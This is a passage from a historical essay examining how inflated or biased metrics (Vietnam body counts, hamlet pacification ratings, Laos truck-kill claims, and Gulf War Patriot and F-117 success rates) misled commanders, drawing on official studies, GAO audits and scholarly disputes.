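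Westmoreland maintained that the body count was, if anything, too low. Askonas partly agrees, arguing from what historians now know of North Vietnamese casualties that the headquarters total was off by no more than 15 or 20 percent. He adds that shelling and bombing accounted for more of the counted dead than small patrols did, and that officers assessed those strikes more cautiously. The scattered remains and the canteens make the claim about caution hard to accept.

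Moïse gives a better reason for thinking the total was close. Americans never saw the bodies of most communist soldiers who died, because many died of disease or under bombs in places no patrol visited, and comrades carried other bodies away. He thinks these unseen deaths at least roughly balanced the false claims.

If he is right, the total is useful to a historian estimating the communist side's losses, but it was much less useful to a commander judging which of his brigades was fighting well. If one battalion invents 100 bodies and 100 enemy soldiers die of malaria in another province, the national total is correct even though the battalion's report is worthless.

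The estimate of enemy dead in Lam Son 719, the 1971 raid into Laos, was more than 13,600, which is hard to believe given the size of the North Vietnamese force. The tonnage of ammunition that the South Vietnamese general staff reported destroying was just as hard to believe. By their own figures, the South Vietnamese had 3.6 men wounded for each one killed. Even at two wounded for each man killed, 13,600 dead would mean about 41,000 casualties, more than the whole force North Vietnam sent into the battle. At one for one, the total would be about 27,000, which is hard to believe of an army whose attacks were strongest at the end.

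South Vietnamese troops also searched about 55 areas that B-52s had bombed and attributed 2,674 deaths to the bombers. Other aircraft and artillery had hit many of the same places, so nobody could tell which weapon had killed whom. American intelligence agencies considered the search reports inflated, but they accepted the overall figure for deaths from air strikes because most bombed areas had never been searched. This is Moïse's balancing argument, but it is much weaker when applied to a single operation. It can be used to justify almost any number unless someone separately estimates the uncounted deaths.

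### Operation Speedy Express

In the northern Mekong Delta, the best check on the body count was the number of weapons captured. Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Infantry Division sent out many small patrols there in Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to the end of May 1969. It reported 10,899 enemy killed and 2,579 captured. It also captured 688 individual weapons and 60 crew-served ones, about one weapon for every fifteen dead. Daddis puts American deaths at 242, while *A My Lai a Month* puts them at 267. The kill ratio Daddis quotes, 40.8 to 1, fits the higher figure.

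If all 10,899 of the dead had carried weapons, the division failed to recover at least 93 percent of those weapons. The command said that aircraft had killed many of the men, often at night, that guerrillas could drop their rifles into the canals and paddies, and that fast-moving troops had little time to search. Each explanation probably accounts for some of the missing weapons, but troops with little time to search for rifles also had little time to identify the dead.

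The division's own report also stated that many members of guerrilla units carried no weapons. *A My Lai a Month* disputes this and describes the guerrillas as well armed. Even if the division was right, its explanation removed the easiest way to tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer. If troops had recovered one weapon in five, the 748 they found would imply about 3,700 armed men among the dead. The other 7,200 could have been unarmed guerrillas, porters, civilians or deaths that never happened, and the count does not distinguish among them.

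John Paul Vann, the senior American pacification adviser in the delta, thought the division was turning civilians against the government. Ewell defended his methods, and the Army promoted him to a higher command.

### How an adviser graded a hamlet

The body count did not show whether the government controlled the countryside, so in the autumn of 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to devise a measure of pacification. The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. Every month, an American adviser in each district graded every hamlet he could assess from E (worst) to A (best) on eighteen indicators. Some covered security (Viet Cong military and political activity and the strength of friendly forces), and the others covered development (local administration, health, education and welfare, and the economy).

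A computer in Saigon combined the marks into one letter grade for each hamlet. In an A hamlet, the government had essentially driven out the Viet Cong and was providing services. B and C hamlets were reasonably secure. The Viet Cong had a significant presence in D hamlets at night and dominated E hamlets after dark. Hamlets that the Viet Cong plainly controlled went into a separate category, VC.

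Combining the marks could hide poor security, which mattered most. Suppose the computer averaged them, counting A as 5 and E as 1. A hamlet with a new school and a busy market might get a B on each of nine development indicators but a D on each of nine security indicators because guerrillas came through most nights. Its average would be 3, a C, so it would count as reasonably secure.

Advisers rated an average of about 37 hamlets each, with eighteen marks per hamlet, or 666 marks a month, on subjects from tax collection to farm output. One contemporary writer estimated that 99 percent of Army advisers lacked the language and cultural knowledge to understand what was going on in their districts. They depended on interpreters and local officials. A hamlet chief who expected the Viet Cong to stay after the Americans left had good reason to be careful about what he told advisers.

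Advisers also had reason to avoid giving low ratings. A lieutenant downgraded his hamlets after the enemy wiped out a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, and several colonels promptly summoned him to explain. According to a congressional study, another adviser who had reported a decline said it might be "a long time in hell" before he downgraded another hamlet. In May 1967, after a briefing on the new system, Westmoreland wrote in his notes that reports had again been distorted on the optimistic side. The command was by then publishing the results, although it warned in its documents that they might not be reliable before midsummer.

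After the 1970 revision, advisers no longer assigned the letter grades themselves. They answered factual, multiple-choice questions, and a computer scored the answers. This made it harder to deliberately move a hamlet from one grade to another, but it did not give advisers better information, because they still learned many of their facts from the same interpreters and officials.

### From letters to a national percentage

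The command calculated a single national figure by dividing the number of people living in A, B and C hamlets by the population it had rated. Counting hamlets instead of people gives a lower figure, because secure hamlets were larger on average. The shares below are calculated from Moïse's tables of the monthly reports.

| Month | Hamlets rated A, B or C | Population rated A, B or C | Hamlets with no rating |
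|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | 55% | None listed |
| January 1968 | 45% | 62% | 916 |
| May 1968 | 40% | 56% | 1,160 |
| January 1969 | 60% | 70% | 1,668 |
| January 1970 | 81% | 90% | None listed |

The share of the population under government control could rise even if no hamlet improved. If the government controlled six of ten hamlets with 1,000 people each, and bombing drove everyone in one enemy hamlet to the government's side, that share would rise from 60 to 70 percent. This happened on some scale, since Moïse describes Viet Cong areas that almost everyone had fled, mainly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombs and shells.

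The command also changed which people it counted. The rated population rose from 10.8 million in January 1969 to 16.7 million a year later, largely because the later figure covered towns and cities as well as hamlets. Townspeople mostly lived under government control, so part of the rise from 70 to 90 percent came from counting them. The new scoring method may also have affected the percentage.

The share of secure hamlets also depended heavily on the line between C and D. Of the 6,851 hamlets rated secure in January 1969, 4,255 had a C. If a quarter of those deserved a D, the share would fall from 60 to 51 percent. An adviser with 37 hamlets would raise his district's figure by five points if he gave two borderline hamlets a C instead of a D.

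A central criticism in Ben Connable's RAND study of counterinsurgency assessment, summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), is that assessments rely too heavily on aggregated numbers. The hamlet percentage is a good example. An adviser who knew that guerrillas came through one village every Thursday had to reduce that knowledge to a letter rating, which was then averaged with others.

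### Tet and the case for trends

In January 1968, 62 percent of the rated population lived in hamlets rated secure. Some of the Tet offensive's attacks at the end of that month came from villages that the command considered among the most pacified. The ratings did not predict the attacks because they recorded what the Viet Cong had been doing in a hamlet, and the Viet Cong had good reason to do little there before an offensive. An adviser could not easily distinguish a hamlet that guerrillas had left from one where they were waiting.

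The ratings did change afterward. By May the secure share of hamlets had fallen by almost five points, and by the following January it had risen by twenty. Defenders of the system could reasonably argue that an adviser who was too generous in January was probably just as generous in May, so the change between the two months was sound even if both ratings were too high.

If every unrated hamlet belonged to the Viet Cong, the share of secure hamlets would be 42 percent in January 1968 and 53 percent in January 1969. If every unrated hamlet was secure, the shares would be 49 and 65 percent. The ranges for the two months do not overlap, so the improvement over the year does not depend on who controlled the unrated hamlets. The fall after Tet is less certain, because the range for May 1968, 37 to 46 percent, overlaps with the one for January 1968.

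This test assumes that advisers' standards stayed the same, but there is evidence that they changed. James Sewell, who worked in the pacification program, recalled "a bit of grade creep" even where conditions had hardly changed. If advisers grade a little more generously each month, the ratings rise just as they would if the hamlets were improving. Advisers also left after a year or so, and a successor with different standards could change a hamlet's grade even if conditions there had stayed the same.

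Evidence from outside the rating system is therefore more useful than a long series of ratings. Analysts in McNamara's department suggested comparing the ratings with Viet Cong tax collections. By 1969, those collections and Viet Cong recruiting had fallen sharply, which supports the improvement shown in the ratings, though not its size. The government's hold on the countryside probably did improve a good deal between 1968 and 1970.

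Opinion was harder to measure. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification program from 1967, said its purpose was to win people over to the government's side, but the eighteen indicators behind the hamlet ratings mostly recorded programs and activities. In March 1967, 48 percent of South Vietnamese in a CBS News survey said their lives had become worse over the past year.

In Kinnard's survey, 75 percent of the generals said the hamlet ratings had weaknesses but were about as good as anyone could devise. Moïse also thinks the ratings were probably more realistic than the body count, and the results of Speedy Express support this view. At the end of 1969, fewer than half the hamlets in Dinh Tuong and Kien Hoa, two of the delta's provinces, were rated as under government control, compared with about 80 percent nationally. These provinces may have lagged before Ewell's division arrived,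 so the ratings don't prove that it did harm. But they indicated a serious problem in an area where the body count suggested great success.

### One flaw each?

The record only partly supports the idea that each measure failed for its own reasons. In that account, the truck count failed because of a bad rule and a lack of ground truth, the body count because of pressure and mistaken identity, and the hamlet ratings because they relied on personal judgment that a computer made look precise.

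| | Truck count | Body count | Hamlet ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that allowed errors | A 40mm hit counted as a kill | Any dead man of fighting age counted as an enemy | A hamlet with a D for security could still get a C overall |
| Could the person reporting inspect the target? | Almost never | Often, but not after much of the bombing and shelling | Yes, but seldom at night or without an interpreter |
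| Evidence that pressure changed reports | Little for the gunships | Strong | Strong |
| Did errors cancel out? | No | Perhaps, in the national total | Mostly not |

Career interest was a bigger problem with the hamlet ratings than personal judgment. Moïse considers it by far the most important source of bias, because both American and Vietnamese officers who looked better when a district improved could influence its grades. The second bias he identifies had nothing to do with judgment. Where the Viet Cong had complete control, Saigon sometimes did not recognize that a hamlet existed, so it was left off the list to be rated.

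The body count also had a flawed rule, and the pressure to report more bodies made the flaw worse. An officer who wanted a higher figure could often get one without lying, by deciding that an unarmed man had been a guerrilla. Even a soldier who could examine the body might not know which side the man had been on.

The three measures differed most in how easily someone could correct them later. Seventh Air Force could estimate what its gunship claims would have been under a stricter rule, apparently because crews had noted which trucks burned or exploded. Analysts could regrade a hamlet by giving more weight to its security marks. No one could recalculate a report of 250 enemy dead, because it did not record who the dead were, where they lay or whether anyone had seen them.

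## Who doubted the figures, and why did they stay in use?

The first doubts about the truck count came from inside the Air Force, before crews made their largest claims. Pacific Air Forces challenged the Commando Hunt III total in May 1970, five months before Commando Hunt V began. Colonel Tilton, whose reconnaissance wing had confirmed few of the claimed kills, accepted that sightings by forward air controllers and other crews were a great help, but he warned Seventh Air Force not to rely on them exclusively. The command kept relying on them, and the next season's claims were twice as high.

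Nalty reports that during Commando Hunt V, the commander of a special operations unit complained that controllers were telling commanders "what they want to hear, not what actually is happening." A controller often had to grade a strike he had directed himself, so he had a stake in the result even if nobody pressed him. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked at an Air Force control center in Thailand, later called the totals "impossible to prove" and "highly suspect." Even General Butcher, who had recently commanded Task Force Alpha, thought the unit was "nice to have" but not essential.

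Colonel Fairbrother knew that people found the totals unbelievable, but he insisted that the trucks his men claimed were "in fact destroyed," because they had blown up or burned. But he could vouch only for his own crews, not for the AC-130s that made most of the claims.

Some officers doubted the number of trucks reported destroyed but still believed the bombing worked. General Momyer said that claims at times reached twice North Vietnam's truck inventory, yet he rated Commando Hunt V the best interdiction campaign up to that time. He believed the quiet spring of 1971 proved the bombing was working, and an officer who thought so had little reason to insist on a more accurate count.

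### The command graded its own strikes

Seventh Air Force planned the strikes, collected the crews' reports and published the results. It also answered questions about its own figures, including a query from Pacific Air Forces about the truck count, and the truck total did not change after that query.

The command also assessed its own bombing of the roads near the mountain passes. From October to December 1970, two-thirds of the strike sorties in southern Laos targeted roads, mostly at the entrances from North Vietnam. Pentagon systems analysts found that the road bombing had not significantly reduced the supplies coming in, and they found no evidence that it had helped aircraft destroy more trucks.

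General Clay, who led Seventh Air Force that season, had argued that it was hard to compare delaying supplies with destroying them, so commanders also had to use their judgment. He wrote that in "the judgement of this command" the bombing had been effective. He had some evidence, since traffic surged whenever the B-52s paused. But a commander who can rely on his own judgment when measurements disappoint him is unlikely to conclude that he has failed. A later study at his own headquarters acknowledged that the bombing may have gained time until the gunships were ready, but advised against repeating it.

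Clay was more skeptical in 1972, when he headed Pacific Air Forces and the Joint Chiefs wanted to use sensors to police a cease-fire. He doubted that charts of sensor signals would convince a peacekeeping agency. He also cited "the lack of demonstrated results" from Igloo White as a reason not to make sensors the main method of surveillance.

### No number to replace the count

The independent checks suggested that the claims were too high, but none produced a total that could easily replace them. Even the CIA reached its lower figure by discounting the crews' claims.

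Officials still needed a number to make decisions. On 28 June 1971 the deputy secretary of defense sent Kissinger the Department of Defense's *Air Operations in Southeast Asia* (1971), a paper on how many sorties to fly over the next two years. Its analysts conceded that a lack of hard data made it very difficult to estimate how many the war required. But they thought they could estimate the effect of small changes, using the crews' claims from November 1970 through April 1971.

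| Aircraft | Sorties against trucks | Trucks reported destroyed or damaged | Trucks per sortie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-130 gunship | 1,286 | 12,268 | 9.54 |
| AC-119 gunship | 486 | 2,193 | 4.51 |
| B-57G bomber | 804 | 1,821 | 2.26 |
| F-4 fighter | 4,345 | 1,293 | 0.30 |
| All aircraft except gunships | 8,616 | 4,292 | 0.50 |

By this measure, gunships hit about sixteen times as many trucks per sortie as the other aircraft. The analysts suggested that a different mix of aircraft could destroy more trucks without flying more sorties, and two of the budget options included six additional AC-130s.

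The claims were better suited to comparing aircraft than to measuring North Vietnam's losses. Even if AC-130 crews had reported four trucks for every one they hit, while F-4 crews reported perfectly, the AC-130s would still have hit about 2.4 trucks per sortie, eight times the F-4s' 0.3, so it was reasonable to prefer gunships.

But the claims were a poor guide to what six more gunships would add. AC-130s already patrolled the busiest roads they could safely reach. In the paper's maps for April 1971, most gunship claims were in the center and south of the trail area, and most jet claims were in the north, where missiles and guns were more dangerous. Extra gunships would probably have found fewer trucks each, and could not simply have replaced the jets near the passes.

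The Joint Staff, the officers who worked for the Joint Chiefs, thought the count was too low in one respect, because it left out numerous unreported trucks that they argued B-52s, radar-guided strikes and delayed-action bombs had destroyed near the passes. This could well have been true of some trucks, but the argument gave the analysts no way to estimate how many.

The lack of an alternative does not fully explain why the analysts used the original claims, because Seventh Air Force had already published its recount of the AC-130 claims in its May report on the campaign. The gunships would still have ranked first under the recount, which may be why nobody thought the correction worth making. But the correction mattered a great deal to anyone judging how badly the campaign had hurt North Vietnam.

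### Trusting the trend

Even people who rejected the totals usually accepted that Commando Hunt V had destroyed more trucks than earlier campaigns. They reasoned that a count with a constant error could still show a trend, just as a scale that always reads ten pounds too high can still show weight loss. But comparing the campaigns this way required the error to stay the same, and the 40mm rule had changed it. According to the recount, the rule accounted for more than half of the apparent increase in destroyed trucks since Commando Hunt III.

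A new aircraft had no earlier record to compare with, so its reputation depended even more on its crews' reports. In its 90-day combat evaluation, the B-57G destroyed or damaged about 0.72 trucks per sortie. The rate rose to 2.0 over the next two months. An Air Force study of the year's operations in Laos called the season's results "even more impressive" because crews had listed so few trucks as only damaged, and it did not treat the high ratio of destroyed to damaged trucks as a warning. Air Force headquarters described the bomber as a baseline for developing better night-attack aircraft.

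Part of the improvement was probably real. Traffic grew heavier as the season went on, and the crews had gained experience. They also reported many more fires and explosions, though these reports were not independent evidence. The bomber's standard load was four incendiary bombs and two laser-guided ones, so 2.3 trucks per sortie meant at least one truck for every two or three weapons. An incendiary bomb might catch several trucks in a convoy, so the rate was possible, but it was high enough to need checking. The number of claims also varied from 1,931 to 2,103, depending on who tallied them.

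The aircraft also had faults that were missing from the claims. According to Nalty, haze made its sensors less effective for much of the dry season, and flares or fires could blind them. Its engines burned so much fuel that it could stay over the trail for an hour at most, and it could not refuel in the air. Its radar could not track convoys from far enough away, so technicians removed the sets when the season ended and sent them back to the United States for modification.

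In the summer of 1972 General Slay called the B-57G a "disaster." He was judging the aircraft, so his remark doesn't show that its crews' claims of destroyed trucks were false. Nalty attributes most of the B-57G's success to its laser-guided bombs, which F-4s could also carry. But the crews' claims had made it look like the best truck killer after the gunships, and Department of Defense analysts had passed that ranking on to Kissinger.

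### Money and the withdrawal

Planners got the first funding for the electronic barrier without having to show that it worked. In January 1967 the White House gave it the highest national priority for spending. A project member quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine joked that if the planners had asked the Army for 10,000 chocolate cream pies by noon the next day, they would have got them "without any questions."

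By 1971 the bombing had also become part of President Nixon's plan for leaving Vietnam. He was withdrawing American troops while South Vietnam's army took over the fighting, and he needed to show that this was working. On 22 March, as the South Vietnamese retreated from Laos at the end of the Lam Son 719 raid, he said in a television interview that the raid had cut road traffic south of Tchepone, a supply center on the trail, by "perhaps 75 percent." General Abrams's headquarters had claimed 20 percent. After the retreat, the sensors detected slightly more trucks heading south than when the raid began, though some must have been replacing supplies used in the battle.

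Abrams also counted an unchanged figure as a success. Intelligence indicated that about as much material reached South Vietnam through Laos in March 1971 as in March 1970. He argued that the enemy had wanted to send more, so the unchanged amount was "a degradation due to air interdiction." He may have been right about what Hanoi wanted, but by this reasoning a commander could call any unchanged figure a success if he believed the enemy had wanted to send more.

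There is little sign that officials in Washington pushed gunship crews to report more trucks. More likely, the need for good news made senior officials less eager to lower the total. A Defense Department review group concluded that nobody could accurately measure how many supplies the bombing had destroyed or how long it had delayed the rest. The group still recommended continuing the bombing, with South Vietnam eventually taking it over.

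### What Congress could see

Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check the figures. When Senator William Proxmire criticized the "electronic battlefield," the popular name for the sensor program, he relied on business, trade and military magazines. He warned that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children, and that much of the equipment could break if handled roughly. Senator Barry Goldwater accused him of giving away a closely held secret and said the subject was so highly classified that even the Armed Services Committee had been unable to hold hearings on it.

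A special subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings on the program. *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971), the published volume, covers 18, 19 and 24 November 1970. By the end of that month, crews had flown only about 7 percent of the sorties they would fly against trucks in Commando Hunt V, so senators could not have asked about the campaign's record claims. They could have asked about the challenge from Pacific Air Forces the previous May only if someone had told them about it.

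The Air Force played a Senate committee a recording of a work gang, which proved that the microphones worked but not that the strikes were effective. To question the Air Force's claims about destroyed trucks in 1971, Senate staff needed access to the embassy's estimate of North Vietnam's truck fleet.

Outsiders had trouble establishing even the program's cost. In March 1971 a member of Congress put the cost of the electronic battlefield at $3.25 billion. The GAO, which investigated federal spending for Congress, replied with a figure that covered only the sensors, surveillance systems and related munitions that the barrier's planning group had developed for Southeast Asia. That figure left out tactical data systems, so the two totals measured different things. The auditors also had to prepare an unclassified version of their findings.

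### Were the skeptics always right?

The CIA doubted the truck claims and used a formula to discount them. It also challenged two other important military estimates. In 1967 it argued that Westmoreland's command was undercounting the enemy. Much of the dispute was over whether to include part-time village militia. A joint American and South Vietnamese study that May had greatly raised the estimates for guerrillas and militia, but the command dropped some of these categories from its official total.

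Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, later charged that the command had deliberately kept the total low so that the war would seem to be going well. A CBS documentary repeated the charge in 1982, and Westmoreland sued the network but dropped the case before a verdict. Moïse, who admits he is not neutral, thinks CBS was right on its main point, that pressure from superiors led military intelligence officers to compile estimates they did not believe. He faults the documentary for letting viewers think President Johnson did not know, and for giving little time to witnesses who denied any distortion.

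The political scientist James Wirtz attributes the quarrel to different definitions of a combatant. He also suggests that the Tet offensive showed the command had overestimated the enemy's combat troops, an idea Moïse calls preposterous. The two explanations of the quarrel are partly compatible, since officers can sincerely disagree about a definition and still prefer the one that makes the war look better.

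The second dispute was over the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, and here the CIA was wrong. Chinese ships began unloading weapons there in December 1966, and Cambodian army trucks took most of them toward communist bases along the South Vietnamese border. The American command in Saigon thought the port was the main source of arms for enemy forces in most of South Vietnam. The CIA thought those forces got most of their weapons by the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

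CIA analysts had good reasons to be cautious. Many of the reports about the port came from low-level agents repeating hearsay, and the command tended to treat a larger number of reports as stronger proof. The analysts also reasoned that Hanoi would not rely on a route that Cambodia could close at any time.

In 1970 the CIA obtained more than 12,000 pages of shipping records from a Cambodian officer who had managed the traffic. The records listed about 21,000 tons of weapons and ammunition delivered by April 1969. The command's estimate of 17,800 tons was about 15 percent too low, and the CIA's estimate of 7,100 tons was about two-thirds too low. Only about 850 tons had reached Cambodia by land through Laos.

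The agency had been more careful with its sources than the command, but Thomas Ahern, a CIA historian, concluded that its analysts had looked hard for flaws in every report about the port while accepting the land route with almost no reports from agents. The command had also made mistakes, even counting some grain shipments as arms, but its total was much closer to the true figure.

The CIA's mistake also weakened one of its arguments against the bombing. In 1968 it had argued that the trail was supplying enemy forces even in the far south despite the air strikes. But most of those forces' weapons had come by sea, so the weapons were poor evidence that bombing the trail had failed.

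The Americans had no comparable records of trucks lost on the trail, so officials had to decide whose estimate to trust. Nixon told his intelligence advisers in 1970 that Sihanoukville was "one of the worst records ever compiled by the intelligence community." George Carver, a senior CIA officer, thought the failure left the agency's director, Richard Helms, vulnerable in any later dispute, because opponents could always answer, "Yes, but that's what you said about Sihanoukville." The CIA had better grounds for doubting the truck claims, but its credibility with the White House fell just as crews began reporting record numbers.

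## Did the Gulf War and Kosovo repeat the pattern?

Skeptics of the truck count in Vietnam could not visit the targets and had little chance to argue their case in public. Both were easier in the next two large American air campaigns. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles fell in and around friendly cities, where people could look for wreckage. After NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999, inspectors searched the ground on foot. If jungle and secrecy alone had caused the overstatement in Vietnam, official claims in these campaigns should have been close to the truth.

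### Thirty-three out of thirty-three

Iraq began firing Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia in January 1991, after a US-led coalition started bombing Iraq to force its army out of Kuwait. The Scud was a Soviet ballistic missile that Iraqi engineers had lengthened to double its range. The US Army defended both countries with the Patriot, a missile that Raytheon had built to shoot down aircraft. When Iraq invaded Kuwait the previous August, the Army had only three Patriots that could destroy a ballistic missile's warhead. By January it had several hundred.

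The Patriot system was far more automated than anything the Air Force had used on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Its radar tracked the incoming missile, its computer steered the interceptor and recorded the result, and American crews in Saudi Arabia set the system to launch automatically.

General Schwarzkopf, the American commander, told reporters on 30 January that Patriots had destroyed all 33 Scuds they had engaged. On 15 February President George Bush told Raytheon's workers that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. After the war the Army lowered its figures several times. Most of the statements below come from Hildreth (1992), *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for Congress. The overall rates for May 1991 and April 1992 come from a panel of physicists, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot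 Performance in the Gulf War*.

| Date | Official claim |
|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | 33 of 33 Scuds destroyed (100%) |
| 15 February 1991 | 41 of 42 intercepted (98%) |
| March 1991 | 45 of 47 intercepted (96%) |
| May 1991 | 69% success |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, 59% overall |

These rates covered only Scuds that a battery had "engaged," meaning it had fired at least one Patriot at them. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding about 100. The Patriot battery had not properly detected it, apparently because the computer had miscalculated the Scud's position. Success rates per engagement did not include this failure of recall.

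### What counted as an interception

The Patriot's fuse, a small radar, set off the warhead when it sensed a target nearby, throwing out about 900 metal pellets of 50 grams each. The missile had to explode within roughly 5 to 10 meters of a Scud's warhead to have a good chance of destroying it. But the program's chief engineer told government auditors that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance and the system would still record a kill.

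The pellets spread out as they flew, so at six times the distance the pattern was 1/36 as dense. A burst that would hit the warhead with nine pellets from the right distance would hit it with only a quarter of a pellet, on average, from six times as far. A battery would therefore hit such a warhead at most about once in four attempts, but its computer could record a probable kill every time.

The explosions in the sky also misled people. A Patriot that found no target destroyed itself after a set delay, so spectators and television audiences saw a flash whether or not the missile had come near anything. Israeli investigators found that on the Patriots' first day of action in Israel, batteries reported hits on Scuds that flew on and exploded on the ground. The batteries were reporting only that the Patriot warheads had gone off at the intended time and place.

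The Scuds also broke up as they fell, so their warheads came down among pieces of fuel tank that the radar could mistake for the warhead. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched, or about 71 missiles, were fired at debris or false targets.

An "interception" could mean that a Patriot had exploded near a Scud, or near a piece of one. The Patriot's computer could count a kill without any impact, a looser standard than that of the gunship crews in Laos, who had counted a shell's impact as a destroyed truck.

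### No damage, so a kill

After the war the Army could not rely on the computer's indications alone, so it scored each engagement. A "warhead kill" meant a Patriot had destroyed the Scud's warhead or turned it into a dud. A "mission kill" meant a Patriot had diverted the Scud and it had caused no significant damage in the defended area. A "no kill" meant a warhead had exploded on the ground and caused significant damage.

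In most cases the Army's evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead was that no damage had been reported. That was reasonable evidence in Tel Aviv, where an exploding warhead would be hard to miss, but much weaker in the Saudi desert. Hildreth estimated that in about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the Scud could have been heading for open or sparsely populated land.

One engineer carried out the main survey of damage in Saudi Arabia, spending 24 days there in February and March 1991. Richard Davis of the General Accounting Office (GAO) told a House subcommittee in April 1992 that the survey covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements (Davis, 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*). The engineer reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when workers had often filled the crater and removed the debris. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead was of a fuel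 tank.

The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an office in the United States had compiled from telephone calls. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The official responsible told the auditors that he had meant the spreadsheet only to keep his colleagues up to date and had never analyzed the data.

The House committee's investigators noted that some Scuds the Patriots never engaged also broke up in flight and landed without exploding properly. If a fifth of all Scud warheads were faulty, batteries that missed every time would still get credit for about a fifth of the Scuds they fired at.

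The team doing the scoring was not independent. It consisted of nine officials from the Patriot program office and related Army offices, along with staff from Raytheon. The Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis by April 1992. Seventh Air Force had similarly graded its own strikes, but without a contractor.

By the time of the hearing, the Army had dropped the spreadsheet and redone its assessment. It now claimed to have destroyed 52 percent of the warheads it engaged, but had high confidence in only 25 percent. Major General Jay Garner told the subcommittee that the Army knew the Patriot had been successful but had no scientific proof. He said the Army had collected the best data it could in a war rather than on a test range.

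GAO then examined the high-confidence cases and reported in *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) that about 9 percent of engagements had strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, which might show, for example, that a Patriot had come close to the Scud but not that it had destroyed the warhead. Out of about 44 engagements, those shares are about four and seven Scuds.

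Four is a minimum, like the 171 trucks that photographs confirmed in Laos, because engagements without good evidence may also have succeeded. GAO's report did not give an overall success rate.

### What television cameras recorded

Lewis and Postol (1993), two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied news footage, which the Army had left out of its scoring. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, they examined 33 attempts to intercept 18 Scuds and found no unambiguous case of a Patriot destroying a warhead.

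Television cameras record 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at two kilometers a second covers about 70 meters between frames. A Patriot had to explode within about 10 meters of the Scud, so the footage was too coarse to prove a hit, but it could reveal a large miss. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap on the screen between the Scud and the center of the Patriot's explosion was at least about three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. When a Patriot was fired at a Scud over Riyadh on 26 January, the gap was nine times that distance, or roughly 630 meters.

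In other attempts, the fireball hid the Scud on the screen. Lewis and Postol then followed the point of light that came out of the fireball. If they saw a flash when it reached the ground, they concluded that the warhead had survived and exploded.

GAO auditors were skeptical of this method. Experts from universities, industry and government, consulted for *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), told them the footage was too slow and too poor to establish hits or misses. But GAO did not make its own technical review of the videos. The physicists' panel, Sullivan and colleagues, examined the method and found most of the objections unconvincing. A flat picture can make a miss look closer than it was, but it cannot make a burst ten meters from the target look hundreds of meters away. The panel concluded that the Army should have used the footage, and that the Army's scores absolutely contradicted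 those from the videos.

Two Raytheon engineers and a physicist who had defended the Patriot at the 1992 hearing answered the panel in Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War"*. They argued that Lewis and Postol's tests made it almost impossible for a Patriot to count as a success. They also grouped the 29 engagements that Lewis and Postol had by then scored as failures, according to the strongest evidence of failure in each.

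| Main evidence of failure | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
| Only clear misses on the video | 4 |
| Light came out of the fireball unchanged | 3 |
| Flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

They accepted the eight cases of ground damage as failures but thought a flash was weak evidence of failure. By the panel's own figures, an intact Scud hitting the ground would release about twice as much energy as its warhead exploding, so a harmless impact could produce a bright flash. This objection is partly convincing, but it applies less to the many Scuds that had already broken up, since a warhead falling alone carried much less energy.

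Their other objection is harder to answer. In two of the four engagements with only clear misses, people had recovered Scud debris with Patriot parts or fragment holes in it. If the debris came from those engagements, the video method had mistaken hits for misses. But the table understates the evidence from misses, because four of the eight engagements with ground damage also had only clear misses.

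The wartime claims were wrong even by the account of the Patriot's defenders. The Army claimed 45 successes out of 47, which left two failures, but the defenders accepted eight failures in a sample that covered only about two-thirds of the engagements. The number of warheads destroyed is much less certain. The Army's final claim of 52 percent implies about 23, strong evidence supports about four, and the video analysis found no certain cases.

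### Stealth aircraft and guided bombs

During the Gulf War, the public also got its first long look at guided bombs and the F-117, a stealth aircraft that radar had trouble detecting. Coalition air forces flew about 40,000 attack sorties in 43 days. Afterward the Pentagon, the Air Force and the plane's manufacturer reported that the F-117 hit its targets with 80 percent of its bombs.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared accuracy claims with the strike records. About a third of the hits that F-117 units reported either lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data, so GAO put the hit rate for bombs that pilots dropped at between 55 and 80 percent. Pilots dropped bombs on only about 75 percent of scheduled strikes, so a scheduled strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target.

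The Pentagon's figure was therefore the highest the evidence allowed, and it left out strikes in which the aircraft dropped no bomb. Using it, a planner who assigned one bomb to each of 100 targets might expect 80 hits. By GAO's figures, about 75 aircraft would drop their bombs and between 41 and 60 targets would be hit, so the planner would have to send some of the aircraft back.

This error was much smaller than the one in Laos. GAO's auditors still regarded the F-117 as highly effective, and even a 41 percent hit rate was far higher than a jet could have achieved against trucks in 1971. But in their summary they judged many postwar statements by manufacturers and the Pentagon about the F-117, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs to be "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable."

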